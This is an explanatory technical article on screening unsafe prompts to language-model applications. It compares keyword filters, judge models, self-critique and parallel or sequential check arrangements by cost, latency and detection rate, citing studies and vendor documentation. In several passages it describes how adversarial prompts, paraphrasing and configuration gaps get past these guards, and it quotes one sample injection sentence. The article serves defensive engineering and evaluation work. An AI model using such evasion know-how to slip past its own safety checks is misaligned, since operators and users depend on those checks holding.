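# Screening unsafe prompts: the cost and detection rate of keyword filters, judge models, self-critique, and parallel or sequential checks

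## Five ways to screen a request

An application built on a language model, such as a support chatbot, passes the model whatever users type. Most requests are harmless, but some users ask for things the operator does not want to supply, such as help with fraud or diet advice for a person with an eating disorder. Developers train their models to refuse these requests, but the training leaves gaps, and some users write adversarial prompts, which are unsafe prompts worded or disguised to get through. Operators therefore add checks around the model.

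A guard is any check that decides whether a request or an answer may pass. The main model is the language model that answers the user, and a model call is one request to any language model, including one used as a guard. A guard adds expense and delay, catches some share of the unsafe prompts (its recall), and blocks some share of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

Five designs are common: the keyword filter, the judge model, self-critique, parallel checks and sequential checks. The first three are kinds of checker and the last two are ways to arrange several checks, so it is a little misleading to list all five as alternatives, as people often do. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards against adversarial prompts, similarly sorts guards by when they act (before, during or after the main model's work) and, separately, by technique (fixed rules, a trained classifier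 or a language model). Guards that act during the work mostly need access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually lack, so the designs here all act before or after.

### Two requests and three kinds of checker

*Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) describes guards for a chatbot that supports people with eating disorders, designed after a US charity suspended its own bot, Tessa, for giving weight-loss advice. This section compares the five methods on two of the paper's sample requests. The first, "Give me a 1200 calorie meal plan", is unsafe under the paper's policy, though it would be routine on a fitness app. The second, which asks for healthy recipes for people with diabetes, is harmless.

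A keyword filter matches text against fixed words or patterns and makes no model call. It usually sits in front of the main model and checks the raw request. If its list includes a number followed by "calorie", the meal-plan request matches, the application returns a stock refusal and the main model never runs. The recipe request matches nothing and goes through unchanged. Matching is literal, so none of the three sample patterns that Reddy and Reddy print would stop their own meal-plan request. The numeric pattern requires "cal" or "calories" as a whole word, and the request contains "calorie". Their working list is longer and may well catch it. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) also describes filters that respond to a match by asking the user to clarify, or by cutting out the offending part and sending on the rest. A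 small classifier, a trained model that outputs a score or label instead of text, can sit in the same position.

A judge model is a language model, separate from the main one, that receives a text and a written safety policy and returns a verdict. It can check either the prompt or the answer. If it checks the prompt, the main model starts only after the judge passes the request. The judge returns "unsafe" for the meal-plan request, so the application refuses it, but passes the recipe request to the main model. If the judge checks the answer, the main model first writes a draft, which the application holds back while the judge reads it. The user then gets either the draft or a refusal.

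In self-critique, the main model checks its own answer. After it drafts a meal plan, the application sends the draft back in a second call and prompts the model to judge whether the text is harmful. If the model answers yes, the application discards the plan. The recipes pass the same check and reach the user. Self Defense, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues survey, works this way. In a variant called the single-call verdict, the model returns its answer and a safety verdict on it in one call.

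The labels on published systems don't reliably show which kind of check they use. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library for building guards, has a check named "self check input". NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* shows that this check gives the user's prompt to the main model before any answer exists, so it is prompt screening rather than self-critique. Jaiswal and colleagues define "self-examination" as a review by the same model or another one, but use a dedicated judge, DeepSeek-R1. Reddy and Reddy use the term "judges" for the same small Gemma 2 model that writes the answers, run under a different prompt, so their output judge is self-critique in the sense used here. They acknowledge that reusing the model risks correlated failures, where the checker fails on the same texts as the writer. It helps to know which model did the checking before comparing two published results.

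### At once or in turn

Sequential checks run one after another. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* lists the fixed order used in a commercial product: a keyword filter, a step that masks personal data, the customer's own checks, a judge for the results of software tools, a judge for the user's message, the main model, and then a similar series of checks on the answer, ending with an output judge. The meal-plan request stops at the first check that blocks it, and no later step runs. The recipe request has to pass every check that applies to it, so the delays add up. When a check that needs little compute decides whether one that needs more will run, the sequence is called a cascade.

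Parallel checks start at the same time, so the wait is as long as the slowest check. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard* documents a gateway that sits between users and the model and sends each request to every guard at once. If a guard blocks the request or hits an error, the gateway cancels the others. The main model receives the request only if every guard passes it. The meal-plan request therefore starts every check, even if one would have been enough.

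Judge models can run in parallel or in sequence. Traefik's sample set-up runs two in parallel, Llama Guard 3 (a judge model from Meta) for unsafe content and GPT-4o for off-topic messages, but an operator could run them in sequence by configuring them as separate steps. Self-critique can also run either way. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* runs a content-safety judge in parallel with a self-check of the answer. Parallel checks need to be independent of each other. If one check alters the text, for instance by masking a name, another may read the text before or after the change depending on timing, and NVIDIA recommends running such checks in sequence.

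### Three meanings of "parallel"

From here on, "parallel checks" means running several checks at once, as just described. For example, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails simultaneously evaluates a prompt against all the policies the customer has configured, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

OpenAI's developer tools use "parallel" differently, to mean that a check runs while the main model is already answering, even if there is only one check. This is the default in OpenAI's agent-building kit, according to its manual page, *Guardrails*. For the meal-plan request, the judge and the main model both start, and the application stops the run once the judge returns its verdict. By then the main model may have produced billable text or used a tool. The alternative setting holds the main model back until the check has finished. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends holding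 the main model back where starting it is too costly or too risky, and running the check alongside it where speed matters more than wasted work.

People also use "parallel" for a single pass that covers several categories of harm. Traefik's sample prompt for Llama Guard lists fourteen, from violent crimes to elections, and one call covers them all. WildGuard, another judge model in the survey by Wang and colleagues, checks in one pass whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The application makes one model call with a longer question, so from its side nothing runs concurrently. That call is a single point of failure, compared with fourteen if each category had its own check.

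When a vendor says its guards run "in parallel", it may mean with each other or with the main model. Only the second meaning implies that a blocked request might still use a main-model call.

### Before the answer or after it

A check on the prompt needs only the prompt, so it can finish before the main model starts. If it blocks the prompt, the main model doesn't generate an answer, and AWS charges only for the evaluation. When a guard blocks the answer instead, the AWS customer pays for evaluating the prompt, generating the answer, and evaluating the answer.

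Self-critique cannot make that saving because it checks the answer. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a paper on detecting harm from a model's internal states, points out that the main model must finish before a response filter can evaluate what it wrote. The single-call verdict eases this constraint a little, because the model can leave the answer empty when it recognises a harmful request, but the call still takes place.

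The early check has no access to the main model's answer, so it has to predict from the wording of the request whether that answer will do harm. It also often receives less text than the main model does. AWS lets developers check only the user's own input and leave out system instructions, search results and conversation history. That is reasonable if those parts would cause false alarms, but anything harmful in them then reaches the main model unchecked. Sample configurations can limit the check's input further without making this obvious. In one Traefik sample, the template for a moderation service forwards only the first entry in the list of messages, so a guard copied from it would never receive the user's second turn.

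An answer check examines the model's actual output, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt. It may not see the prompt, though. NVIDIA's simpler template for checking outputs includes only the answer, while its longer one adds the user's prompt, and Llama Guard also reads both. Without the prompt, a checker can't judge a reply such as "yes, that amount is fine" because it doesn't know what the amount refers to. An answer check also comes too late if the main model has already sent an email or deleted a file through a tool, since blocking the answer doesn't undo the action. Cloudera's sequence therefore has a separate judge for tool calls, and its output judge skips them. A service that shows words as the model produces them must also choose when to check. Traefik collects the whole answer first, which ends live display. Reddy and Reddy would halt a streamed answer at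 the first failing signal, but the user may already have read the start of it.

A guard in either position has no access to the main model's internals. It works from the same text that an attacker writes and reads, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* argues that the defender therefore has no information advantage.

### When the check itself fails

Sometimes a guard produces no usable verdict because the service behind it times out, or because a judge model writes a paragraph where the program expects a yes or a no. A guard is fail-closed if it blocks whenever this happens. In Reddy and Reddy's design, the application drops the answer if the verdict is unsafe or if it cannot parse the verdict. The drawback is that a fail-closed guard also blocks harmless requests, such as one for diabetic recipes, when the checker is down.

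Products differ in their defaults and in what they call them. In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, a check that fails to execute counts as not triggered, and the request continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe" mode, although it is the opposite of fail-closed. The stricter "Fail-Secure" mode raises an exception, which the application must handle. Traefik's gateway returns a server error if any guard has an error, so it fails closed on errors. But its sample condition blocks a request only if the judge's reply contains the word "unsafe", so a rambling reply that never uses the word lets the request through. An operator who wants a fail-closed guard would do better to require an explicit "safe".

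### Model calls per request

The table counts all model calls, including the main model's answer, for a request that a guard blocks and for one that passes. The counts are derived from the guard positions described above and assume no retries. An application without a guard makes one call per request.

| Design | Calls if blocked | Calls if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter on the prompt | 0 | 1 |
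| Judge model on the prompt, before the main model | 1 | 2 |
| Judge model on the prompt, beside the main model | 2, the answer perhaps cut short | 2 |
| Judge model on the answer | 2 | 2 |
| Self-critique in a further call | 2 | 2 |
| Self-critique as a single-call verdict | 1 | 1 |
| Two judges on the prompt, parallel | 2, one perhaps cancelled | 3 |
| Two judges on the prompt, sequential | 1 or 2 | 3 |
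| One judge on the prompt, then one on the answer | 1 or 3 | 3 |

The last row has the same structure as the default self-checks in NeMo Guardrails, which use the main model instead of a separate judge. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a paper on automated responses to security alerts, reports one call for a blocked request and three sequential calls for a request that passes. The one-call figure applies only to requests blocked at the prompt check, since a request blocked at the answer check has used all three calls.

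Running two prompt judges in sequence instead of in parallel saves a call only on requests that the first judge blocks. On a service where nearly all traffic is harmless, the right-hand column makes up most of the bill, and there both arrangements make the same number of calls. Calls also differ in price. A judge may return a single word where the main model writes a page, and the judge's instructions can be short or long. NVIDIA offers a brief and a detailed prompt for each self-check, and notes that the detailed one uses more tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill.

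## Measuring cost and detection on one scale

Two judges that make one model call each can still differ widely in cost and delay if one replies with a single word and the other writes a page of reasons first. To compare designs, an operator therefore needs to know how many calls and tokens each guard uses, how much money and delay it adds, how many unsafe prompts it catches, and how many harmless ones it blocks. These figures are easiest to compare when they all cover the same number of requests, such as 10,000.

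### Tokens and money

A model call has input tokens (the judge's instructions, the policy and the text to check) and output tokens (whatever the model writes). Providers usually price them separately, so one call costs:

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The cost of 10,000 judge calls depends on how many tokens the judge reads and writes. At hypothetical prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the calls cost about $6 if the judge reads 600 tokens and writes one token each time. They cost about $16 if it also writes a 200-token rationale, and about $60 if it writes one token but reads 6,000 tokens of conversation.

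Delay depends much more on how much the model writes than on how much it reads. OpenAI's developer guide *Latency optimization* estimates that halving the output may roughly halve the delay, while halving the prompt may save only 1–5%. Microsoft's *Performance and latency* also says that prompt size matters less than output length, though very long prompts slow a call down. In the example, the judge that reads 6,000 tokens costs the most, but the judge that writes a rationale is probably the slowest.

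In *Optimizing LLM prompts for low latency*, the software company incident.io reports that removing the written reasoning from one model call cut the output from 315 tokens to 170 and the delay from 11 seconds to 7. The task was not a safety check, but a judge's rationale also consists of output tokens. The delay fell proportionally somewhat less than the token count, as one would expect if part of each call is fixed overhead. OpenAI notes that every request adds a network round trip and recommends merging steps into one call where possible, as the single-call verdict does.

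OpenAI's *Cost optimization* treats cost and delay as linked, since fewer requests, fewer tokens and a smaller model reduce both. But running the same checks at the same time, instead of one after another, shortens the user's wait without changing the bill.

### Adding up the delay

Let d₁, d₂, … dₙ be the times that the checks take on one request, and m the time that the main model takes. If every check passes the request, the total delay is:

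- checks in sequence, then the main model: d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + m
- checks in parallel, then the main model: max(d₁, d₂, … dₙ) + m
- checks in parallel, beside the main model: max(d₁, d₂, … dₙ, m)

In an example with invented times, a small classifier takes 40 ms, a quick judge 500 ms, a slower judge 1,500 ms and the main model 3,000 ms. The main model's first words appear 400 ms after it starts, and the application shows nothing until all the checks have passed.

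| Arrangement | First words | Complete answer | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 400 ms | 3,000 ms | 1 |
| Checks in sequence | 2,440 ms | 5,040 ms | 3 |
| Checks in parallel | 1,900 ms | 4,500 ms | 3 |
| Checks beside the main model | 1,500 ms | 3,000 ms | 3 |

Running the checks in parallel saves 540 ms but does not reduce the number of calls. The slowest check determines the total checking time, so speeding up the classifier or the quick judge would not shorten it. Starting the main model at the same time saves another 1,500 ms on the complete answer. OpenAI describes this as "zero added latency" if the request turns out to be harmless, which is true of the complete answer as long as the main model is slower than every check. On a service that displays words as the model writes them, though, the user still waits 1,500 ms for the first word instead of 400 ms, unless the operator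 shows text that a check may later reject.

Latency is different for blocked requests. When the checks run in sequence, a prompt that the classifier blocks is refused after 40 ms, and neither judge runs. A prompt that only the slower judge catches is refused after 2,040 ms in sequence and 1,500 ms in parallel. Measuring a cascade also requires averaging over many requests, because its more expensive check runs on only some of them.

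The formulas assume that parallel checks do not slow each other down. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running checks in parallel mainly when they spend their time waiting for outside services. Three checks that compete for one processor may take nearly as long together as they would one after another.

Response times also vary from request to request, so an average can hide long waits for a minority of users. Operators usually look at the median, the time within which half of all requests finish, and the 95th percentile, which one request in 20 exceeds. If three parallel checks each exceed their own 95th percentile independently, about one request in seven (1 − 0.95³, or 14%) waits for at least one slow check, so the highest of the three percentiles can understate the 95th percentile for the group. Adding up the 95th percentiles of sequential checks usually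 gives too high a figure, because the checks are rarely all slow at once unless they share an overloaded provider. Timing the whole chain is safer than computing its percentiles from those of its parts.

The acceptable delay depends on the service. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a guard for ordinary processors, puts the typical production limit for a check before the main model at under 50 ms. Both judges in the example are too slow for that limit, however well they detect unsafe prompts.

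### When unsafe prompts are rare

Besides recall and the false-positive rate, precision and F1 are common measures of detection. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that were unsafe. F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1 by taking their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a guard with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% screens 10,000 requests, of which 1% are unsafe, it catches 95 of the 100 unsafe requests and blocks 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of its 293 blocks, 95 are correct, so its precision is 32%. A blocked request is about twice as likely to be harmless as unsafe.

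The table applies the same guard to traffic with different shares of unsafe prompts.

| Unsafe share of prompts | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% | 0.964 |
| 10% | 84.1% | 0.892 |
| 1% | 32.4% | 0.483 |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.087 |

The guard is identical in every row. Recall and the false-positive rate stay put because each concerns only one kind of prompt, as Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, point out. Precision mixes the two kinds, so it falls as unsafe prompts become rarer, and F1 falls with it. An appendix to *Steering LLMs?* (2026) sets out the algebra, which can be rearranged as:

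F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + k × false-positive rate)

Here k is the number of harmless prompts for each unsafe one. It is 1 in a balanced test set and 99 in traffic with 1% unsafe prompts, so the same false-positive rate produces 99 times as many false positives per unsafe prompt in that traffic.

F1 scores from test sets with different shares of unsafe prompts therefore cannot be compared, and the ranking of two guards can even flip. Suppose a stricter competitor has a recall of only 80% but a false-positive rate of 0.2%. On a balanced test set it scores 0.888 and loses to the guard in the table. At 1% unsafe traffic it scores 0.801 and wins easily. Siblini and colleagues, whose own field is payment fraud, propose restating precision and F1 at a common share. Anyone who knows a guard's recall R and false-positive rate F can do this for a service where a share s of the prompts is unsafe:

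precision = s × R / (s × R + (1 − s) × F)

F1 alone does not allow this unless the publication also states how many prompts of each kind the test contained and gives one of the other rates.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated precision at different ratios of harmless to unsafe prompts for guards against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an application's instructions. The best guard they trained themselves had a precision of 0.893 with nine harmless prompts to each unsafe one and 0.070 with 999 to one. The same guard had an F1 above 0.98 on an ordinary test set.

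### Recall at a stated false-positive rate

A guard that blocks every prompt has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. Many guards output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the application blocks a prompt. A lower threshold raises both rates. A fair comparison of two guards uses their recall at the same low false-positive rate.

Researchers often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a guard gives a random unsafe prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. It averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would accept, so it can be high even when a guard performs poorly at a usable threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four guards that read the main model's internal signals, on four main models and twelve families of adversarial prompts.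 One guard reached an average AUROC of 0.962 on Llama 3 but caught only 17% of adversarial prompts on average when its threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate. None of the four exceeded 42% at that setting on any model. For one family, recall jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a small change in the threshold can decide whether a guard looks useless or perfect. These guards differ from the keyword filters and judges that most operators would use, but AUROC can mislead in the same way for any guard with a threshold.

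The right threshold also depends on the traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set one guard to block 5% of carefully written harmless instructions. At the same threshold, it blocked 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the main model. An operator who wants a particular false-positive rate would do better to set the threshold on a sample of the service's own harmless traffic.

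A very low false-positive rate can mean that a screening system blocks too little. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on screening encrypted prompts, found that Llama Guard blocked 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two competitors blocked one and three. The competitors also stopped fewer adversarial prompts, and the paper attributes their low false-positive rates to permissive rules.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

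The false-positive rate depends on which harmless prompts the test contains. Nearly any guard will allow a request for a lasagne recipe, but harmless prompts that share words or topics with unsafe requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, are harder to classify.

The *PIDS-Bench* guard with an F1 above 0.98 blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it blocked 31% of the 872 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim chose from public collections because they touch on security or on how language models work. In a similar test, a simpler guard assigned an injection probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions that would resist manipulation. Even their plain keyword rule, which caught only 3.5% of unsafe prompts in the ordinary test, flagged 22.9% of a larger set of harmless look-alikes. This suggests that the topic's vocabulary causes part of these false alarms,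 whatever the type of guard.

Neither of the obvious remedies worked. Moving the threshold did not help much because the guard was confident in its mistakes, giving nearly a third of the look-alikes a score of 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim also retrained the guard with 419 extra harmless examples, which cut its false-positive rate from 48% to 0.1% on look-alikes they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A vendor could honestly report the 0.1% rate to a buyer who would then see the guard block nearly one in three questions like those in the public collections.

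False alarms also occur on prompts outside computer security. *COGNIT-Guard* used harmless legal questions that contain alarming terms, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime. A general-purpose classifier with no training for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 such questions, or 36%.

Precision falls when unsafe prompts are rare, and it falls further when harmless prompts look like unsafe ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined guards that watch AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control. With 2% of cases unsafe, one guard with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. About a quarter of the harmless cases were look-alikes. Precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all look-alikes. A precision figure therefore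 needs to be reported with the share of unsafe prompts and the kind of harmless prompts tested.

An operator's actual rate lies between the ordinary figure and the look-alike figure, depending on how often users raise sensitive subjects. A legal advice service's or hospital's rate will be much closer to the look-alike figure than a recipe site's will.

### What a small test can prove

A guard that catches all 50 of an operator's unsafe test prompts may still have a recall below 100%. The usual error bar extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p, the observed share among n prompts, so it has zero width when p is 1 and doesn't show this uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method understates uncertainty in small tests generally, and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM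 Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results.

When a guard catches all n unsafe prompts in a test, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for its recall is n / (n + 3.84). For 50 prompts that is 92.9%, so a perfect score is compatible with a true recall of about 93%. A guard whose true recall is 95% would catch all 50 about one time in 13. To support a claim of at least 99% recall, the guard would have to catch all of 381 unsafe prompts.

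The same calculation applies to wrongful blocks, where small tests are even less informative. If a guard blocks none of 50 harmless prompts, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 7%, which would mean about 700 wrongful blocks among the 9,900 harmless requests in the earlier example.

These intervals also assume that the prompts are independent. Fifty rewordings of one request are closer to a single test than to fifty. In the data that Tehabsim and colleagues used, one family of adversarial prompts has 500 entries that all contain the same request. They built a replacement with 850 different requests before drawing conclusions, and in this case the results barely changed. An average over families can also hide large differences between them. At the 5% setting on Llama 2, one of their guards caught an average of 57% of adversarial prompts, but the rate ranged from 3% for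 one family to 96% for another.

Recall on a fixed set of adversarial prompts overstates recall against a person who adapts to the guard, because that person can try a different prompt after a block. Neither *PIDS-Bench* nor *Beyond AUROC* tests against such attackers. New prompts alone can also lower performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a substantial drop on novel prompts compared with public test prompts, and finds no guard with both few misses and few wrongful blocks.

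### An attempt to measure all three together

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, measured detection, wrongful blocking and delay in one study. They compared five open-source guards, five commercial services and four general-purpose models acting as judges. They gave each judge three sets of instructions in turn: a short list of forbidden categories, a detailed policy, and the detailed policy with an instruction to reason step by step before the verdict. The researchers tested every system on five collections of adversarial prompts and five of mostly harmless ones, including PHTest, whose harmless prompts look harmful.

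The scores are weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for finding unsafe prompts and for recognising harmless ones, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind in the collection. The table gives a selection of the results. PHTest and Awesome are harmless collections, and SAGE and Long are adversarial ones. The delays are averages from the adversarial tests.

| Guard | PHTest | Awesome | SAGE | Long | Mean delay |
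|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.773 | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.819 | 0.20 s |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.05 s |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.897 | 0.494 | 0.96 s |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.463 | 1.04 s |
| GPT-4o, detailed | 0.962 | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.541 | 1.47 s |
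| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.506 | 4.82 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.769 | 8.59 s |

Harmless prompts alone are not enough to judge a guard. Azure scored a perfect 1.000 on the harmless prompts in PHTest but almost nothing on SAGE, as one would expect from a guard that rarely blocks anything. Bedrock did well on SAGE but scored 0.112 on Awesome, a public collection of everyday prompts for chatbots.

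The three GPT-4o rows are the clearest evidence that call counts are misleading. Each verdict takes one call, but the step-by-step version takes more than four times as long as the short one. The figures only partly support Kuamr and colleagues' claim that step-by-step judges are best at detecting adversarial prompts. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on all five adversarial collections, but GPT-4o did slightly better without it on four of the five. On PHTest, every judge scored lower with step-by-step reasoning than with either the detailed or the short instructions. Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from the detailed instructions, which added less than half a second.

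The ranking warrants caution. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guards in the table, and they assembled the set of long prompts on which that guard scored 1.000. In the paper's formal description, each guard checks the main model's answer, but the judges' instructions are to evaluate the user's query, so it is unclear which text some of the guards saw. The result tables give average delays without medians or 95th percentiles, and weighted F1 without separate recall and false-positive rates. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the version of Mistral Large in the study. Written reasoning should also slow their successors, because the delay comes from the number of output tokens, but the exact delays and scores need to be measured again.

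*Reflex-Guard* (2026) proposes to combine detection and computing cost into one efficiency score. Calculating it requires deciding how many milliseconds count as much as one missed unsafe prompt, and an eating-disorder charity would be unlikely to choose the same number as a fitness app.

Reporting the measures separately is more useful. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) does this for guards on a teaching assistant. NeMo Guardrails in its "balanced" setting missed no adversarial prompts, blocked 16.22% of harmless ones and took about 1.5 seconds. In a permissive setting, it missed 2.44% of adversarial prompts and blocked no harmless ones. The paper's own series of quick checks missed 46.34% of adversarial prompts, blocked no harmless ones and took 2.5 ms. If those rates held for 10,000 requests, 1% of them unsafe, the balanced setting would miss no unsafe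 prompts but would wrongly block about 1,600 student questions. The permissive setting would miss two or three unsafe prompts, and the quick checks would miss about 46.

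## Keyword filters and small classifiers

A keyword filter takes less than a millisecond per request, and a small classifier usually takes less than a tenth of a second, so an operator can run them on every request. But their published scores vary widely from one test to the next.

### Building a keyword filter

Suppose a bookshop doesn't want its chatbot to give away the endings of crime novels. A keyword filter first normalises each request so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. It converts the text to lower case, reduces runs of spaces to one and replaces look-alike characters with standard ones, so "WHO is the   Killer?" becomes "who is the killer?". It then compares the result with a list, which might contain the words "spoiler" and "spoilers" and a pattern for "who" followed within three words by "killer" or "murderer". If anything matches, the application returns a stock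 reply. Otherwise the request goes to the next check or to the main model.

This filter correctly blocks "Who is the killer?" but wrongly blocks "Please recommend a crime novel, no spoilers". It also misses "Which of the guests turns out to be guilty?", a paraphrase that contains no listed words. The shop could add "guilty" to the list, but the filter would then block requests for a legal thriller about a guilty client, and most new entries involve a similar trade-off.

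Normalising prompts before screening them can matter more than the keyword list. *Reflex-Guard* puts a small classifier behind a pattern-matching step. In one test, it caught all 100 encoded prompts when the pattern-matching step first restored them to plain text. Without this normalisation, the classifier caught 7.

If a filter matches any run of letters instead of whole words, the entry "ending" also matches "lending" and "spending", so the filter can block harmless prompts. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) is a study built around a game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. With GPT-4o-mini as the main model, the two game levels with a crude string check on the input wrongly blocked 2.4% and 2.2% of ordinary prompts, while the levels without one blocked at most 0.3%.

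### What a non-match means

An operator can use the same keyword list in two ways. In positive-match-only filtering, a match blocks the request, and a request without a match goes on to whatever check would have run anyway. The pattern gate in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* works this way and never marks a text as clean. Alternatively, the operator can treat a non-match as clearance and let the request skip the remaining checks.

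The table compares them for 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe. In this invented example, the filter has a recall of 14% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the judge model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Unsafe caught | Harmless blocked | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Filter blocks matches, judge checks the rest | 91 | 208 | 9,976 |
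| Judge checks only the matches | 13 | 0 | 24 |
| Filter alone | 14 | 10 | 0 |

Positive-match-only filtering cannot lower recall, because it only adds blocks to those the judge would make. At worst, it blocks more harmless requests, which an operator can measure beforehand by running the keyword list over old traffic. Clearance by silence, which skips the judge when no keyword matches, limits the whole system's recall to that of the filter. It saves many judge calls, but here a non-match only lowers the chance that a request is unsafe from 1% to 0.86%, which is too small a drop to justify omitting the check.

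Programmers can switch from one use to the other by accident. If the filter's code returns "safe" or "unsafe", the next developer may reasonably assume that a prompt labeled "safe" is safe. "Match" and "no match" are better names for the results.

In the example, the filter adds only one catch and saves 24 calls, but it has other advantages. An operator can add an entry within minutes of an incident. Corll (2026) also argues in *The Mirror Design Pattern* that the first check should be one that the text under review cannot instruct. An adversarial prompt may contain instructions that a judge model could follow. This can't happen with a pattern list, although people can still evade it by rewording their prompts.

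The low risk also depends on keeping the keyword list narrow. A filter with a 12.9% false-positive rate, as in one of the tests below, would block nearly 1,300 of every 10,000 harmless requests.

### Keyword filters on adversarial prompts

Corll tested 75 hand-written patterns covering ten types of prompt injection and reports 14.1% recall and 99.2% precision. These figures don't quite fit the stated test set of 248 malicious and 276 harmless texts, where 14.1% recall means 35 catches and a single false alarm would lower precision to 97.2%. They may come from a larger set. Either way, the filter was rarely wrong when it flagged a text, but it missed most of the malicious ones.

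Other filters did much better or worse. Shire and Kim's keyword rule caught 3.5% of unsafe prompts, while keywords caught 52% in Reddy and Reddy's test of their eating-disorder chatbot. The highest rate, 68.8%, comes from Rai's *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026). Rai's filter scanned documents that an application retrieves for the main model, not users' prompts. A language model wrote the test documents, and the same attack templates recur across them, which makes the attacks easier to catch with a list of patterns. The filter also wrongly flagged 12.9% of harmless documents.

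Rai also built 120 pairs of documents that share a sentence, harmless in one and malicious in the other. For example, "Delete all previous output" is harmless in a disk utility's manual but malicious in a news story. The filter classified both documents correctly in only 17.5% of pairs. It caught none of 300 passages from an outside collection, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the list, because the passages contained false statements and no instructions for an injection filter to match.

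*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how paraphrasing affects filters, because it tested the same attacks in their original and reworded forms. Rewording lowered the pattern filter's detection rate by 15 percentage points on prompt injection and by 25 on another category of threat.

### From words to scores

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a common tradeoff in which classifiers handle paraphrases better than rules do but flag more harmless questions about attacks. Both happen because a classifier adds up evidence instead of stopping at one match.

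It first turns the text into a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on. In the simplest version these are word counts. During training, the classifier learns a weight w for each number and a constant b. A logistic regression, one of the plainest classifiers, then computes:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The result p lies between 0 and 1, and the application blocks the request if p reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the bookshop's classifier has learned weights of 0.8 for "who", 2.0 for "killer", −1.5 for "recommend", and zero for every other word, with a constant of −1.5. "Who is the killer?" has z = 1.3 and p = 0.79. "Recommend a book about a killer" has z = −1.0 and p = 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the first request and passes the second, whereas a keyword filter for "killer" would block both. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would also block both.

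Word counts still miss words that never occurred in training. Corll instead counts runs of three to five characters, which odd spacing and spelling affect less. Other designs use an embedding, a list of numbers from a small language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The bookshop's "guilty" paraphrase would probably be close to "Who is the killer?" even though the two requests share few words. Producing the embedding takes most of the computing time in these designs.

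### Reflex-Guard and GuardNet

*Reflex-Guard* turns each prompt into an embedding of 384 numbers and passes it to one of seven simple classifiers. On a Tesla T4, a modest data-centre GPU, the logistic-regression version took an average of 53 ms end to end, including about 35 ms for the embedding. The median was 41 ms and the 99th percentile was 326 ms, but only 100 prompts were timed, so the 99th percentile depends on one or two slow ones.

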